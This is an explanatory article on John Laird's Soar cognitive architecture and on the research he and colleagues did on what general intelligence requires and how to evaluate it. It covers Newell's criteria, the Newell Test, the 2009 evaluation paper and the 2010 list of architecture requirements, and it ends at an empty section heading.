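# John Laird's requirements for human-level AI and how to evaluate it

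## Background: Soar, cognitive architectures and Newell's criteria for a theory of mind

John Laird is a computer scientist who did his doctorate under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He is now an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan and co-director of the Center for Integrated Cognition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast episode *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird* (2026) presents his career as a forty-year attempt to build an AI agent with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has pursued this through Soar, a system that he, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s and that he still develops. Laird and several colleagues also took up two questions that apply well beyond Soar: what a system needs to be generally intelligent, and how to tell whether a field is getting closer to building one. Their main answers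 date from 2009 and 2010 and draw heavily on Newell's ideas.

### Architecture and knowledge

Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed, task-independent memories and processes of an agent, as distinct from the knowledge they hold. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms are permanent but whose furniture can be moved or replaced. The other standard comparison is to computer hardware, which can run many different programs. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, express the relation as behavior = architecture × content, so an architecture without content produces no behavior.

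Some of the content is initial knowledge, such as rules for a task or a ready-made dictionary, which developers write or load before the agent starts. The agent learns the rest while it runs. Laird (2022) mentions in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that a robot can get a map of its building either way. Someone watching the robot find its way to the kitchen could not tell whether it had been given the map or had learned it.

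It is hard to judge an architecture by an agent's behavior. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) warn that the programs running on an architecture hide its own contribution. They add that a perfect architecture would be invisible, because an observer could predict everything the agent did from its goals, its task and its knowledge. An architecture's effects become visible where it falls short, in slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue. The boundary between architecture and knowledge is also partly a design choice. Langley and colleagues note that some architectures build in what others leave to knowledge, much as some houses have built-in shelves.

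### How Soar works

Lehman and colleagues explain Soar using the example of Joe, a rookie baseball pitcher who has to choose between a curve ball and a fast ball. This section uses the same example, with the memories of the current version of Soar as Laird describes them.

Working memory holds Joe's present situation: what he perceives, his goal of getting the batter out, intermediate results, and anything he has just retrieved from long-term memory. Soar also has three long-term symbolic memories. Procedural memory contains skills as if-then rules, semantic memory contains facts, and episodic memory contains snapshots of the agent's own past. To answer Laird's example question of when you last saw your aunt, you use semantic memory to recall who she is and episodic memory to recall the occasion.

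Rules fire automatically whenever their conditions match working memory. To retrieve a fact or an episode, an agent must deliberately create a cue, a partial description for which Soar finds the best match. Keeping all the facts in working memory would avoid this step, but the computation needed to match rules rises steeply as working memory grows. Soar records an episode automatically at the end of every decision, but it has no automatic learning for semantic memory, so an agent must store new facts deliberately.

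Each pass through the decision cycle begins with input from the senses and memory. Rules then fire in parallel until none adds anything new. In Joe's case, one rule records which hand the batter uses, which triggers two more rules, one proposing the operator "throw curve" and the other "throw fast ball". An operator, Soar's unit of deliberate action, may be external, like a pitch, or internal, like adding two numbers or querying memory. Further rules evaluate the proposals by creating preferences, which can rank one operator above another or reject one entirely. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator, then the rules for applying it fire and send a motor command.

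Older rule-based systems decided what to do by choosing a rule. In Soar, rules are smaller, and many of them can contribute to one decision. Soar also keeps knowledge of when an action is possible separate from knowledge of when it is wise. It withdraws a proposed action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold. For example, if an object moves into a robot's path, the proposal to drive forward disappears.

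Now suppose Joe has no rule that ranks the two pitches. Without a preference between them, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a new workspace linked to the original one, to break the tie. The same cycle runs there with the same memories available, so the agent can plan ahead, imagine outcomes or search its past. If it gets stuck again, another substate opens below the first. Joe remembers throwing a fast ball to a left-handed batter on a windy day and giving up a home run. Today is also windy and the batter is left-handed, so the memory yields a preference for the curve. This breaks the tie, and the substate disappears.

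Laird describes other kinds of impasse. One occurs when no rule proposes an operator. Another occurs when the agent has selected an operator that it cannot carry out directly, such as "fetch", and has to break it down into finding the object, going to it, picking it up and coming back. A change in the agent's surroundings can also resolve an impasse. If an agent is working out which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, only one proposal remains and the agent selects it.

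Chunking saves Joe from having to repeat this reasoning with the next left-hander. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the reasoning to find which features of the original situation the result depended on. Those features become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Joe's new rule is to prefer the curve if it is windy, the batter is left-handed and both pitches are options. The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires immediately and there is no impasse.

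Laird says that the present version of chunking guarantees rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. The rules can still rest on weak evidence if that reasoning did. Soar would learn a rule about pitching even if the reasoning relied on one home run on one windy day. Chunking also does not operate where the substate's decisions depended on numeric preferences, which Soar's reinforcement learning, a second way of learning procedures, adjusts according to reward.

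For many years the Soar project tried to keep the number of distinct mechanisms to a minimum. Through version 8, Soar had one form of permanent knowledge, rules, and one learning mechanism, chunking. Semantic memory, episodic memory and reinforcement learning came later. Laird rated this enlarged system in 2022 against the requirements he had published with Robert Wray in 2010.

### Symbol systems

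Most of what Soar's memories contain is symbolic, and the word has a technical sense here. A symbol system is a system that builds, combines and interprets structures standing for other things. Newell and colleagues break it down into four functions:

- memory, whose structures persist and which the system can change piece by piece;
- symbols, patterns that give access to structures stored elsewhere, as an address does in a computer;
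- operations, which take symbol structures and compose new ones;
- interpretation, which turns some of those structures into behavior, as a computer does when it runs a program.

A system needs symbols because it must reach distant parts of memory as it works on a problem. It cannot gather everything relevant beforehand, because knowing what was relevant would mean having already solved the problem. Together, the four functions form a loop in which operations build structures and the system interprets those structures as instructions for further operations. Given enough memory, such a loop can carry out any computation. Newell and colleagues concede that no theory covers systems that only approximate this universality, which is a sizeable gap, since every physical system has finite memory and makes errors.

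In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell wrote that the idea of a physical symbol system was the most fundamental contribution AI had made to the study of mind. He hypothesized that the symbols people use every day are the same kind of symbols that these systems use, which would make humans physical symbol systems too.

### Newell's criteria

Newell's other lasting contribution to Laird's project was a list of criteria for a theory of mind. Psychology had produced many good small theories, of short-term memory, reaction times and sentence parsing, but Newell doubted that they would ever combine into a theory of the whole mind. Lehman and colleagues compare the problem to a jigsaw puzzle in which each discipline has cut its own pieces, so nobody knows whether they fit together. The theories must at least be compatible, since a single system, the mind, produces all the behavior. Newell thought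 the only way to check this was to build a unified theory and test it against all the constraints together. His favorite example was theories of short-term memory, which fitted the laboratory data, though no one had checked whether a person with so limited a memory could function intelligently.

By 1990 Newell's list had thirteen criteria. A mind must behave flexibly as a function of its environment, pursue goals rationally, and operate in real time. It must cope with a rich and detailed world, which means perceiving a great deal of changing detail, using vast amounts of knowledge, and controlling a body with many degrees of freedom. It must use symbols and abstractions, and also language. It must learn, acquire capabilities through development, live autonomously within a social community, and have some sense of self. Finally, it must be something that neurons can implement, an embryo can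 grow, and evolution can produce.

The 1980 version was similar, but it had no item on social life and explicitly required robustness in the face of error and the unknown. Its first item, flexibility, was also stricter, because Newell then used the word to mean computational universality. He spent most of the 1980 paper showing that symbol systems have this property.

Newell and colleagues, who reproduced the first ten items of his list in 1989, were aiming for coverage. They admitted that they could not know whether the list was complete, that some items might overlap, and that the function of self-awareness was obscure. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), a critique in the journal *Cognition*, raises a more basic objection. It argues that Newell does not resolve the difficulties faced by the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or the problem of irrelevant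 specification. This problem arises because a running program must settle many details that the theory leaves open, so when the program succeeds, it is hard to tell which parts are responsible. The critique does not conclude that unified theories are impossible.

### The Newell Test

In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University turned Newell's list into an evaluation called the Newell Test. They condensed the list to twelve criteria, attached a question to each, and applied them to two very different theories, their own ACT-R and classical connectionism. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that combines rules and symbolic facts with numerical quantities that govern their use. Its main purpose is to model human performance in detail. Classical connectionism refers to the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s, in which simple units are arranged in layers or loops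 and a learning rule such as backpropagation adjusts the strengths of the connections.

Anderson and Lebiere made one substantive change to Newell's criteria, replacing his requirement for symbols and abstractions. They thought it confused a mechanism with its function and would bias the test against neural networks, so they asked instead whether a theory can combine knowledge from different sources into inferences, metaphors and analogies.

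Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades. They dropped the idea when reviewers persuaded them to include connectionism, because they would have been grading their own theory against a competitor. The final scale compares a theory's performance on each criterion only with its performance on the others. Every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst".

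| Criterion | Question | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible behavior | Is it computationally universal, though fallible? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behavior | Does its behavior work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
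| Dynamic behavior | Can its agents cope with unpredictable surroundings? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday intellectual combinations? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready for a test of language proficiency? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious phenomena are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it produce the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
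| Development | Can it account for how abilities unfold in childhood? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it connect with evolution and other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts map onto brain processes? | Best | Worse |

The grades therefore show where each theory needs work, as Anderson and Lebiere intended, but they cannot be compared across a row. Two theories graded "better" for learning are not necessarily equally good at it, and the grades cannot establish which theory is best overall.

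Connectionism got a poor grade on large knowledge bases partly because of catastrophic interference, in which a network learning new material overwrites the old. Anderson and Lebiere also criticized its flexibility, because each network tended to model a single task. It did relatively well on language, where it had a worked-out approach and many models, though they thought connectionist models "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college admission test. ACT-R earned its "best" because it specifies how long every processing step takes. On knowledge, its models had stayed within small domains.

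In a comment published alongside the paper, the philosopher Joseph Agassi objected that the test was premature because nobody yet understood language or learning well enough to judge whether a theory had captured them. The objection has some force, since several grades, especially those for development and evolution, rest on judgment, as Anderson and Lebiere admitted. But their test was an early attempt to score neural networks on a broad list of this kind, and they gave reasons that a reader can dispute one by one.

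### How a large language model differs

Anderson and Lebiere suspected that taking the criteria seriously would push connectionists toward symbolic processing and something more like ACT-R. The neural networks that later came to dominate AI are of a different kind, and the 2003 grades do not apply to them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large collections of text, and often images and sound, to generate output piece by piece. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A network may have many billions of weights, which normally stay fixed during use.

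An LLM's context window changes during use. It contains the material the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the model's own earlier output. It is the nearest thing an LLM has to Soar's working memory. An LLM's weights match Soar's long-term memory less well. They hold grammar, facts and skills together, without the separate procedural and semantic stores that Soar's designers specified in advance. Ordinary use also adds no record of the model's own experiences to the weights.

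An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools, instructions and often an external memory, so that it can act over many steps. The surrounding software passes the model's requests to a search engine or a code interpreter, puts the results into the context window, and calls the model again. In Soar's terms, the design of the network and the loop around it are part of the architecture. The weights, though learned in training, serve as initial knowledge during use, along with any instructions a developer has written.

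If Joe were an LLM agent, he might well reason his way to the curve ball from a description of the windy day and the earlier home run, but his weights would not change. The software could save a note about left-handed batters and put it into the context window before the next game. This resembles a Soar agent storing a fact and later retrieving it with a cue. Chunking, by contrast, would have given him a new rule that fires without retrieval.

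## 2009: what can be claimed about a human-level system, and how to test it

The Newell Test graded theories of the human mind. In October 2008, five years after it appeared, Laird, Lebiere and other researchers met at the University of Michigan to discuss the related problem of evaluating attempts to build human-level intelligence (HLI) in a machine. Laird, Wray and colleagues (2009) summarized the discussion in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, a six-page paper for the second conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

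Interest in general intelligence was growing again at the time, but the paper describes evaluation as weak. Researchers rarely compared their systems or tested specific claims about them, so it was hard to tell when anyone had made progress. They also had no common tasks or test environments. The workshop deliberately did not propose any, and concentrated instead on the claims people in the field were making, because the claim determines what an experiment has to vary and measure.

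### The goal, and why the Turing test does not capture it

Alan Turing's test of 1950 avoids defining intelligence. A machine passes if judges cannot tell its behavior from a person's. Laird and colleagues object that the test is informal, imprecise and hard to replicate, and that it covers only some of the abilities people associate with intelligence. It also has no intermediate stages for researchers to aim for. No major HLI project used it, and the main competitors for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, did not seem to be pursuing HLI. Existing definitions of intelligence also gave no practical guidance on comparing current systems.

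Laird and colleagues define the goal as a computer system with the full range of human cognitive capabilities. They do not require it to match human reaction times, error rates or exact responses, so forgetting less than a person does would not count against it. Those matches matter in cognitive modeling, where researchers use architectures such as ACT-R to explain how people think. A model that never makes human mistakes explains human thinking poorly. Researchers pursuing human-level intelligence may borrow ideas from psychology, but they do not have to.

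### What makes such systems hard to evaluate

No single task defines HLI. A system should cope with many kinds of problem, and nobody expects it to find the best solution to each. This complicates testing, because breadth is harder to measure than how close a program comes to the best answer on one task. Breadth also matters within a domain, so a chess engine that can only play, however well, would do badly on a test of breadth. A system with some competence in chess should be able to play the game, teach it, comment on it, and even develop variants such as Kriegspiel, in which players cannot see each other's pieces.

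The abilities of an HLI system also have to work together, which makes it hard to tell which part is responsible for a given behavior. In a cognitive architecture like Soar, planning and language use the same memories and decision process and differ only in the knowledge they use, so there is no separate planning or language module to examine.

That knowledge can also hide what the architecture contributes, as Newell and colleagues had warned. Laird and colleagues worried that good results might mostly reflect clever engineering of prior content (the knowledge developers put into a system before a test), and they wanted experiments to control for that content.

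Finally, an HLI system should exist and learn for a long time. Researchers can repeat a test many times, with variations, if it lasts a few minutes, but they can hardly do this when each run lasts for months. The longer a system runs, the more its behavior also depends on its particular history.

### Four types of claim

Laird and colleagues distinguish four types of claim about whole systems:

- **A system can do something relevant to HLI.** Early work on cognitive architectures, for example, showed that planning or language comprehension could arise from an architecture's basic mechanisms.
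- **A change to a system improves it.** The new version solves more problems or behaves better on a range of tasks. Version 8 of Soar, for example, was more robust than version 7 and better at learning. This is probably the most common type of claim.
- **Two systems differ.** One solves problems that the other cannot, or performs better. Such claims are rarer because someone has to build both systems and apply them to similar tasks.
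- **A system resembles humans in some respect.** Even researchers who do not want to imitate people often have no better yardstick.

Most claims that a system can do something are sufficiency claims, meaning that its design is one way to produce the behavior. A necessity claim, that no system could produce the behavior without some feature, is much stronger. One working program can establish sufficiency, but no number of them can establish necessity, though a single counterexample can refute it. The best-known necessity claim in the field is Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that general intelligence requires a symbol system.

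### AMBR and the problem of prior content

The 2009 paper's example of a systematic comparison between systems is AMBR (Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation), a US Air Force project that began around 2000. In its first round, four teams modeled people doing a simplified air traffic control task, each using a different architecture: ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG or EPIC-Soar (Gluck and Young, 2001, *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*). EPIC-Soar joined Soar to the simulated eyes and hands of EPIC, an architecture for modeling how people do two things at once.

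The controller had to accept, welcome and hand over aircraft by clicking on them and sending messages, and received 50 penalty points for each aircraft that went into a holding pattern for lack of attention. Marshall and Bartels (2005) report in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload* that sixteen people did worse and reacted more slowly with only text messages than when colors also marked the aircraft, especially in heavy traffic. All four models reproduced these trends.

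The models contained a lot of knowledge about the task, so their results don't show that the four architectures were about equally good at multitasking. In *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints*, Rosbe, Chong and Kieras (2001) describe what went into the EPIC-Soar model, including strategies for scanning the radar, rules for deciding which aircraft deserved attention, and ways of coping with an unreliable memory. They write that where psychology offered no data or theory, a modeler might have to collect new data or rely on introspection, intuition or a best guess. Another team using the same architecture could have guessed differently and obtained a different score.

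Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, who had experience with AMBR and several similar projects, make this criticism in *A Comparative Approach to Understanding General Intelligence*, a paper for the same 2009 conference. They argue that when a task takes a lot of work to represent, a model's fit to human data may mainly reflect the task and the modeler's diligence. A team can also tune its model to the available data if the test does not go well beyond that data.

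They therefore proposed a contest with a much simpler task, in which the player keeps a quantity within a target range while outside flows raise and lower it. Teams could adjust their models on training data, but the organizers would then run the models unchanged under new conditions, which makes tuning much less useful. A modeler could still build in prior content by writing a good general strategy in advance, so the organizers also asked for a written account of how each model worked.

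Laird and colleagues concluded from AMBR that controlling for prior content is important and difficult. They thought researchers could compare individual models by experiment on a single kind of task, but that in 2009 it was feasible to compare architectures only by description and analysis.

### What to vary

To test a claim, an experimenter changes one independent variable and measures the effect on a dependent variable. The independent variable may be a component of the system, which the experimenter can add, remove or modify. It may also be a numerical setting, such as the learning rate in reinforcement learning, or the amount of knowledge the system has. The amount of knowledge is easy to vary within one architecture but hard to equate across two that represent knowledge differently.

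Other claims concern the environment or the task, which are often harder to vary systematically. Environments differ in how many objects they contain, how much of each environment the system can perceive, how reliably it can sense and act, and how fast things change compared with its processing. The amount of experience the system has had in an environment also matters. Tasks differ in how many interdependent goals they involve, how long the system must operate, and whether a good-enough solution is acceptable.

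### What to measure

Laird and colleagues call two of their measures, performance and scalability, concrete. Performance covers whether the system finds a solution, how good it is and how long it takes. Since computing time depends on the hardware, they prefer to count steps, such as the number of possibilities examined in a search. Scalability is how performance changes as problems become more complex. It matters because a system that learns for years will accumulate a great deal of knowledge. In *A Multi-Domain Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory*, Derbinsky, Li and Laird examined whether a long-lived Soar agent could keep using its episodic memory and still react in real time, with tests in games, mobile robotics, planning and other domains.

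Measuring only performance rewards engineering for the test. Laird and colleagues therefore want to measure what goes into a system as well as how it performs. If two systems reach the same score on a new task, but one needed twenty new rules and the other two thousand, the first looks much more general. An experimenter can capture this difference by fixing the level of performance and measuring how much knowledge or training each system needs to reach it. When the task is new, this measure is called incrementality, and it covers the added knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs to perform the task.

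AMBR's second experiment would have been a good opportunity to measure incrementality. The new task combined air traffic control with learning a category from examples. In Gluck and Pew's conference summary, also titled *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, Wray and Ronald Chong describe building their entry largely by reusing earlier Soar models, one of air traffic control and one of concept learning. A record of everything they had to add or change would have provided an estimate of incrementality, but comparing it with another team's would require a common unit for rules, parameters and hours of work.

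The remaining measures are more abstract. They concern properties that show up only over many trials, and often over many tasks.

| Property | Question | Guidance on measuring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks and domains can the system handle? | Requires a measure of how diverse tasks are, which the field lacked |
| Expressivity | What kinds of knowledge can it accept and use? | An example only: a system that cannot represent relations will struggle with relational problems |
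| Robustness | How well does it cope when the task changes, or when knowledge is missing or wrong? | Compare the speed and quality of solutions before and after the change |
| Instructability | How well can it acquire knowledge and skills from another agent? | Look at the language the instructor needs, the range of behavior it can learn, and who controls the lesson |
| Taskability | How far can it accept or generate a new task, understand it and start on it without reprogramming? | None, beyond a contrast between people and most systems of the time |
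| Explainability | Can it explain what it has learned or why it is doing something? | A matter of degree, since people cannot justify all their decisions either |

### An illustration: does episodic memory help?

Research on Soar's episodic memory can illustrate the method, since the 2009 paper does not work through an experiment. The claim might be that adding this memory to Soar helps an agent find things it noticed before it needed them. This is a claim that a change improves a system. The independent variable is whether one component, episodic memory, is on or off. The setting could be TankSoar, a game in which a tank moves around a maze, sees little beyond the corridor in front of it, and must find a battery when its energy runs low. The dependent variable is the number of moves the tank takes to reach the battery.

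To control for prior content, both versions should have the same rules and the same time to explore, and should search the same mazes. If the version with memory needs fewer moves on average, that supports the claim. Moving the battery after the exploration phase would test robustness. Counting the rules needed to use the same memory for another task would measure incrementality.

Nuxoll (2007), whose doctoral committee Laird chaired, ran a test of this kind in *Enhancing Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*. The agent with memory came to find the battery about ten times faster than random search. However, unlike a random searcher, it also had a ready-made procedure for turning memories into paths, and it started with memories from earlier exploration. The result therefore shows that memory and the procedure together are enough to find the battery quickly, but not what the memory contributed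 on its own.

In a harder test, Nuxoll took an existing combat agent with 53 rules and replaced its rules for choosing attacks. The new agent recalled what had happened after it took each possible action in a similar situation, and chose the action with the best outcome. After a correction to how it assigned credit for delayed results, it beat the original agent on average. But Nuxoll had selected which features of the situation the agent used as a retrieval cue, and the win depended on that prior content. When the cue included the whole situation, the agent did much worse and lost to the original, even though its memory mechanism was the same.

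The combat test also helps to separate sufficiency from necessity. In *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory*, Nuxoll and Laird explore the hypothesis that episodic memory is critical for architectures that support general intelligence, which is close to a necessity claim. But a Soar agent that used reinforcement learning beat the same combat opponent by a larger margin than the episodic agent did, so episodic memory was evidently not necessary for this game. It might still be necessary for general intelligence, but testing that would require a much wider range of tasks and serious attempts to perform them without it.

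### Properties without scales

The paper's list of properties is useful because it includes some that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as taskability. In 2009 a program could set a record on one task and still be unable to start on any other, and its score would not reveal this. But the paper provides no scale for most of the properties, and Laird and colleagues admit that much work remained on how to measure them. Robustness comes closest to having a scale, because it reduces to changes in performance. For taskability, one could count the new tasks that a system manages to start, but someone must first decide how different two tasks have to be to count separately, which again requires the missing measure of diversity.

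The paper also gives no way to combine the properties. If one system is easier to instruct and another is more robust, researchers can't use the paper to decide which is closer to HLI. It can help them design a test of a specific claim, but not determine whether the field as a whole is making progress.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Ben Goertzel, who attended the workshop, and Jared Wigmore (2011) thought there were some fairly obvious candidates for a test of the final goal, but that good tests of intermediate progress were still hard to devise. They suggested that the reason is synergy among the parts of a general system. If the parts work well only in combination, a half-finished system could perform poorly even though its builders were on the right track, and adding a valuable component might not improve performance until the others were in place.

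Laird and colleagues hoped the next step would be to develop several shared test environments, each with many possible tasks and with tools for running experiments. A 2012 roadmap proposed test scenarios along these lines.

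## 2010 to 2022: twelve requirements for a general architecture, and how Soar scored

The 2009 paper dealt with testing systems after they are built. In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) asked what an architecture must do to support human-level intelligence. They started from eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents (C1 to C8), treated these as influences on how the agent should behave, and derived twelve requirements for its architecture (R0 to R11). They thought that being explicit about these characteristics and requirements might be more productive than directly comparing the features of different architectures.

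*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) used slightly modified versions of both lists as the starting point for a roadmap. Italics mark what the paper added to C1 and C2. R0 appears in its 2010 wording.

| | Characteristic | In plain terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | The environment is complex, with diverse, interacting *and richly structured* objects | Many kinds of things affect one another, *and have parts that matter* |
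| C2 | The environment is dynamic *and open* | Things change by themselves, *and new kinds of things turn up* |
| C3 | Task-relevant regularities exist at multiple time scales | Some useful patterns take seconds to show, others months |
| C4 | Other agents impact performance | People, animals or machines help and get in the way |
| C5 | Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel | Nobody can list all the tasks in advance |
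| C6 | Interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex and limited | The agent perceives and controls only part of its world |
| C7 | The agent's computational resources are limited | Memory and processing speed are finite |
| C8 | The agent's existence is long-term and continual | It carries on from one task to the next, perhaps for years |

| | Requirement | In plain terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
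| R0 | Fixed structure for all tasks | The same memories and processes serve every task |
| R1 | Realize a symbol system | Build, combine and interpret structures that stand for other things |
| R2 | Use modality-specific knowledge | Keep images or spatial layouts in forms that suit them |
| R3 | Use large bodies of diverse knowledge | Hold many facts, skills and memories and still find the right one |
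| R4 | Use knowledge with different levels of generality | Combine broad principles with details of a single task |
| R5 | Use diverse levels of knowledge | Cope whether it knows a lot or a little about the task |
| R6 | Use beliefs independent of current perception | Think about things that are hidden, past or imaginary |
| R7 | Use rich, hierarchical control knowledge | Break large activities down into smaller ones |
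| R8 | Use metacognitive knowledge | Know something about its own knowledge and abilities |
| R9 | Support a spectrum of bounded and unbounded deliberation | Act at once or think at length, as the situation allows |
| R10 | Support diverse, comprehensive learning | Learn all the kinds of knowledge it uses |
| R11 | Support incremental, online learning | Learn from each experience while acting |

R4 concerns the use of both general and specific knowledge, while R5 concerns how much an agent knows about the task in front of it. A household robot might know that fragile objects need a gentle grip, which applies to many tasks, and that the handle of one particular mug is loose, which applies to very few. Using both pieces of knowledge falls under R4. R5 covers the difference between the robot's own kitchen, where it may know everything it needs, and a stranger's kitchen, where it has to search,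 reason or ask. Soar uses the same decision cycle in both kitchens and reaches an impasse only where knowledge is missing.

Laird illustrates R2 with the word "WOW", which reads "MOM" when you imagine it upside down. A list of the three letters would not reveal this, because the answer depends on their shapes. Soar handles such problems with a separate spatial-visual system, which can rotate an imagined object or check whether a planned movement would end in a collision.

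The roadmap's new R0 reads "New tasks do not require re-programming of the agent". Adams and colleagues wanted to let a system change its structure, even dramatically, as long as the agent, not a programmer, makes the changes. They had in mind systems like IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but would have needed significant reprogramming to work in insurance. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. The original R0 follows almost directly from the definition of an architecture as the fixed part of an agent, while the new one is closer to what the 2009 paper called taskability.

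Seven of the twelve requirements (R2 to R8) are about using knowledge, and two are about learning it. Perception and attention have no requirement of their own. This matters in robotics, where Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction*, combined the list with two other sources to work out what a robot needs in order to learn tasks in conversation with a person. Their list of features begins with perception and attention.

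### From characteristics to requirements

Three examples illustrate the method. They are reconstructed from the two lists and Laird's 2022 description of Soar, so Laird and Wray may have divided the steps differently.

R6, beliefs independent of perception, is the simplest. An agent perceives only part of its world (C6), but objects it can't perceive still exist and can affect what it is doing (C1), so it needs beliefs about them too. Laird describes a tabletop robot whose arm moves in front of its camera and hides a red block. An agent that believed only what it saw would conclude that the block was gone. The Soar agent knows that objects persist and can infer that the arm is blocking its view, so it keeps the block in working memory.

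R9 requires the architecture to support a range of deliberation, because no fixed amount of thinking suits every situation. The world keeps changing while the agent thinks (C2), and the agent can think only so fast (C7), so it must sometimes act on whatever knowledge is immediately available. But tasks can also be complex and new (C5), and a quick response to them will often be wrong. In Soar, a single decision takes a short and roughly predictable time, but reasoning in substates can go on indefinitely. An agent can monitor the time it has spent in a substate and settle for an imperfect or even random choice if time is running out.

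R11 requires online learning, because the agent has to keep learning throughout its life. It exists for years (C8), so its designers cannot foresee everything it will meet, and some regularities only show up over such long periods (C3). Its resources are also limited (C7), and reprocessing its entire past whenever it learned something would take more and more computation. Adding a little knowledge after each experience avoids this. Soar's chunking works this way, and its episodic memory saves space by recording only what has changed since the last episode.

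This last derivation has a gap. An agent with a long life must keep learning, but it could learn in batches, acting by day and training by night. R11 follows only if we also assume that the world may change before the next training session, or that the agent may need this morning's lesson this afternoon. How strictly it follows depends on how fast the world changes compared with how often the agent can retrain. In all these derivations, a characteristic makes a requirement plausible without proving it.

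### What the list can and cannot establish

Laird and Wray hypothesize that each of the twelve requirements is necessary for human-level intelligence, but they do not claim that all twelve together are sufficient. They think an architecture that met them all should support human-level behavior across a wide range of tasks, though they do not guarantee it. A single human-level system that lacked one of the requirements would refute the claim that the requirement is necessary.

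They suggested refining the list by building agents and trying them on real tasks, and warned of two difficulties. One is finding tasks and environments in which all eight characteristics are active, since otherwise an architecture can do well without being tested on some of the requirements. The other is that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing abilities it already had. Soar had a mild form of this second problem. It could not meet R3 just by putting more facts into working memory, because matching its rules would have become too slow.

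Adams and colleagues took up the search for suitable tasks and left the problem of extension to individual research groups. They proposed seven scenarios as milestones, arranged by the stages of human development from birth to adulthood. They stressed that the requirements were provisional and expected that each of the many approaches to AGI could produce a slightly different list.

### Does general intelligence require a symbol system?

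If different approaches would produce different lists, some requirements may reflect Laird and Wray's approach more than the world they describe. R1 is the most likely example, because it echoes the symbol-system hypothesis of Newell (Laird's teacher) and Simon. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) notes that some of Soar's implicit assumptions about agents and environments became explicit requirements in the 2010 paper.

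The characteristics provide a reasonable argument for R1. An agent that meets new tasks and new arrangements of objects (C1 and C5) cannot have a ready-made response to each. It has to describe unfamiliar situations by combining parts it already knows, just as a person can follow an instruction to put the small red cylinder to the right of the stove without having heard it before. Laird adds that symbolic structures make reasoning more efficient and general by leaving out perceptual detail, and that they help agents communicate (C4).

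But this is an argument for a function, the ability to combine representations. It does not by itself show that the architecture must realize a symbol system in Newell's technical sense. Anderson and Lebiere had dropped symbols from the Newell Test for much the same reason. Laird came close to agreeing in 2022, when he wrote that constraints on an architecture's structure seem less fundamental than constraints on what it does, though he did not single out symbols.

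In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) complain that most lists of requirements, in a literature that includes Laird and Wray's, rest on researchers' intuitions. They instead derived 19 requirements by analyzing a real job, that of air traffic controllers who manage arriving aircraft. The rules can change from one day to the next, the number of aircraft varies constantly, and mistakes can kill people. Several of the requirements closely match the 2010 list. The system must learn online and throughout its life, know its own limitations, manage its time, and take on new tasks without reprogramming. Their list does not include a symbol system. The nearest requirement is that people should be able to read what the system has learned, because controllers have to trust the system.

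Bieger and Thórisson claim only a minimal set of requirements for one demanding job, so their omission of R1 doesn't refute it. But the omission does suggest that R0 and R11 depend less on the starting point than R1 does.

Another challenge concerns speed. A symbol system needs many symbolic steps to carry out a statistical computation. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) argues that this is too slow if an agent needs statistical and symbolic processing on the same time scale, and proposes that general intelligence requires a hybrid of the two. On this view, limited resources in a changing world (C7 and C2) count against a purely symbolic architecture. Soar is not purely symbolic, since it uses numbers to guide decisions and retrieval, and R2 already requires forms of knowledge other than symbols.

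The opposite extreme, a purely reactive agent, doesn't work well either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes reactive agents as having no internal representation of their environment and responding to stimuli according to rules. Researchers turned to such designs partly because real-world processes are hard to represent in symbols. But a purely reactive agent would lose track of the block behind the robot's arm. The characteristics support a need for internal representations and some way of combining them. They don't settle whether an architecture must provide symbols from the start or whether a system could learn something equivalent.

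### Wang's objection to lists of functions

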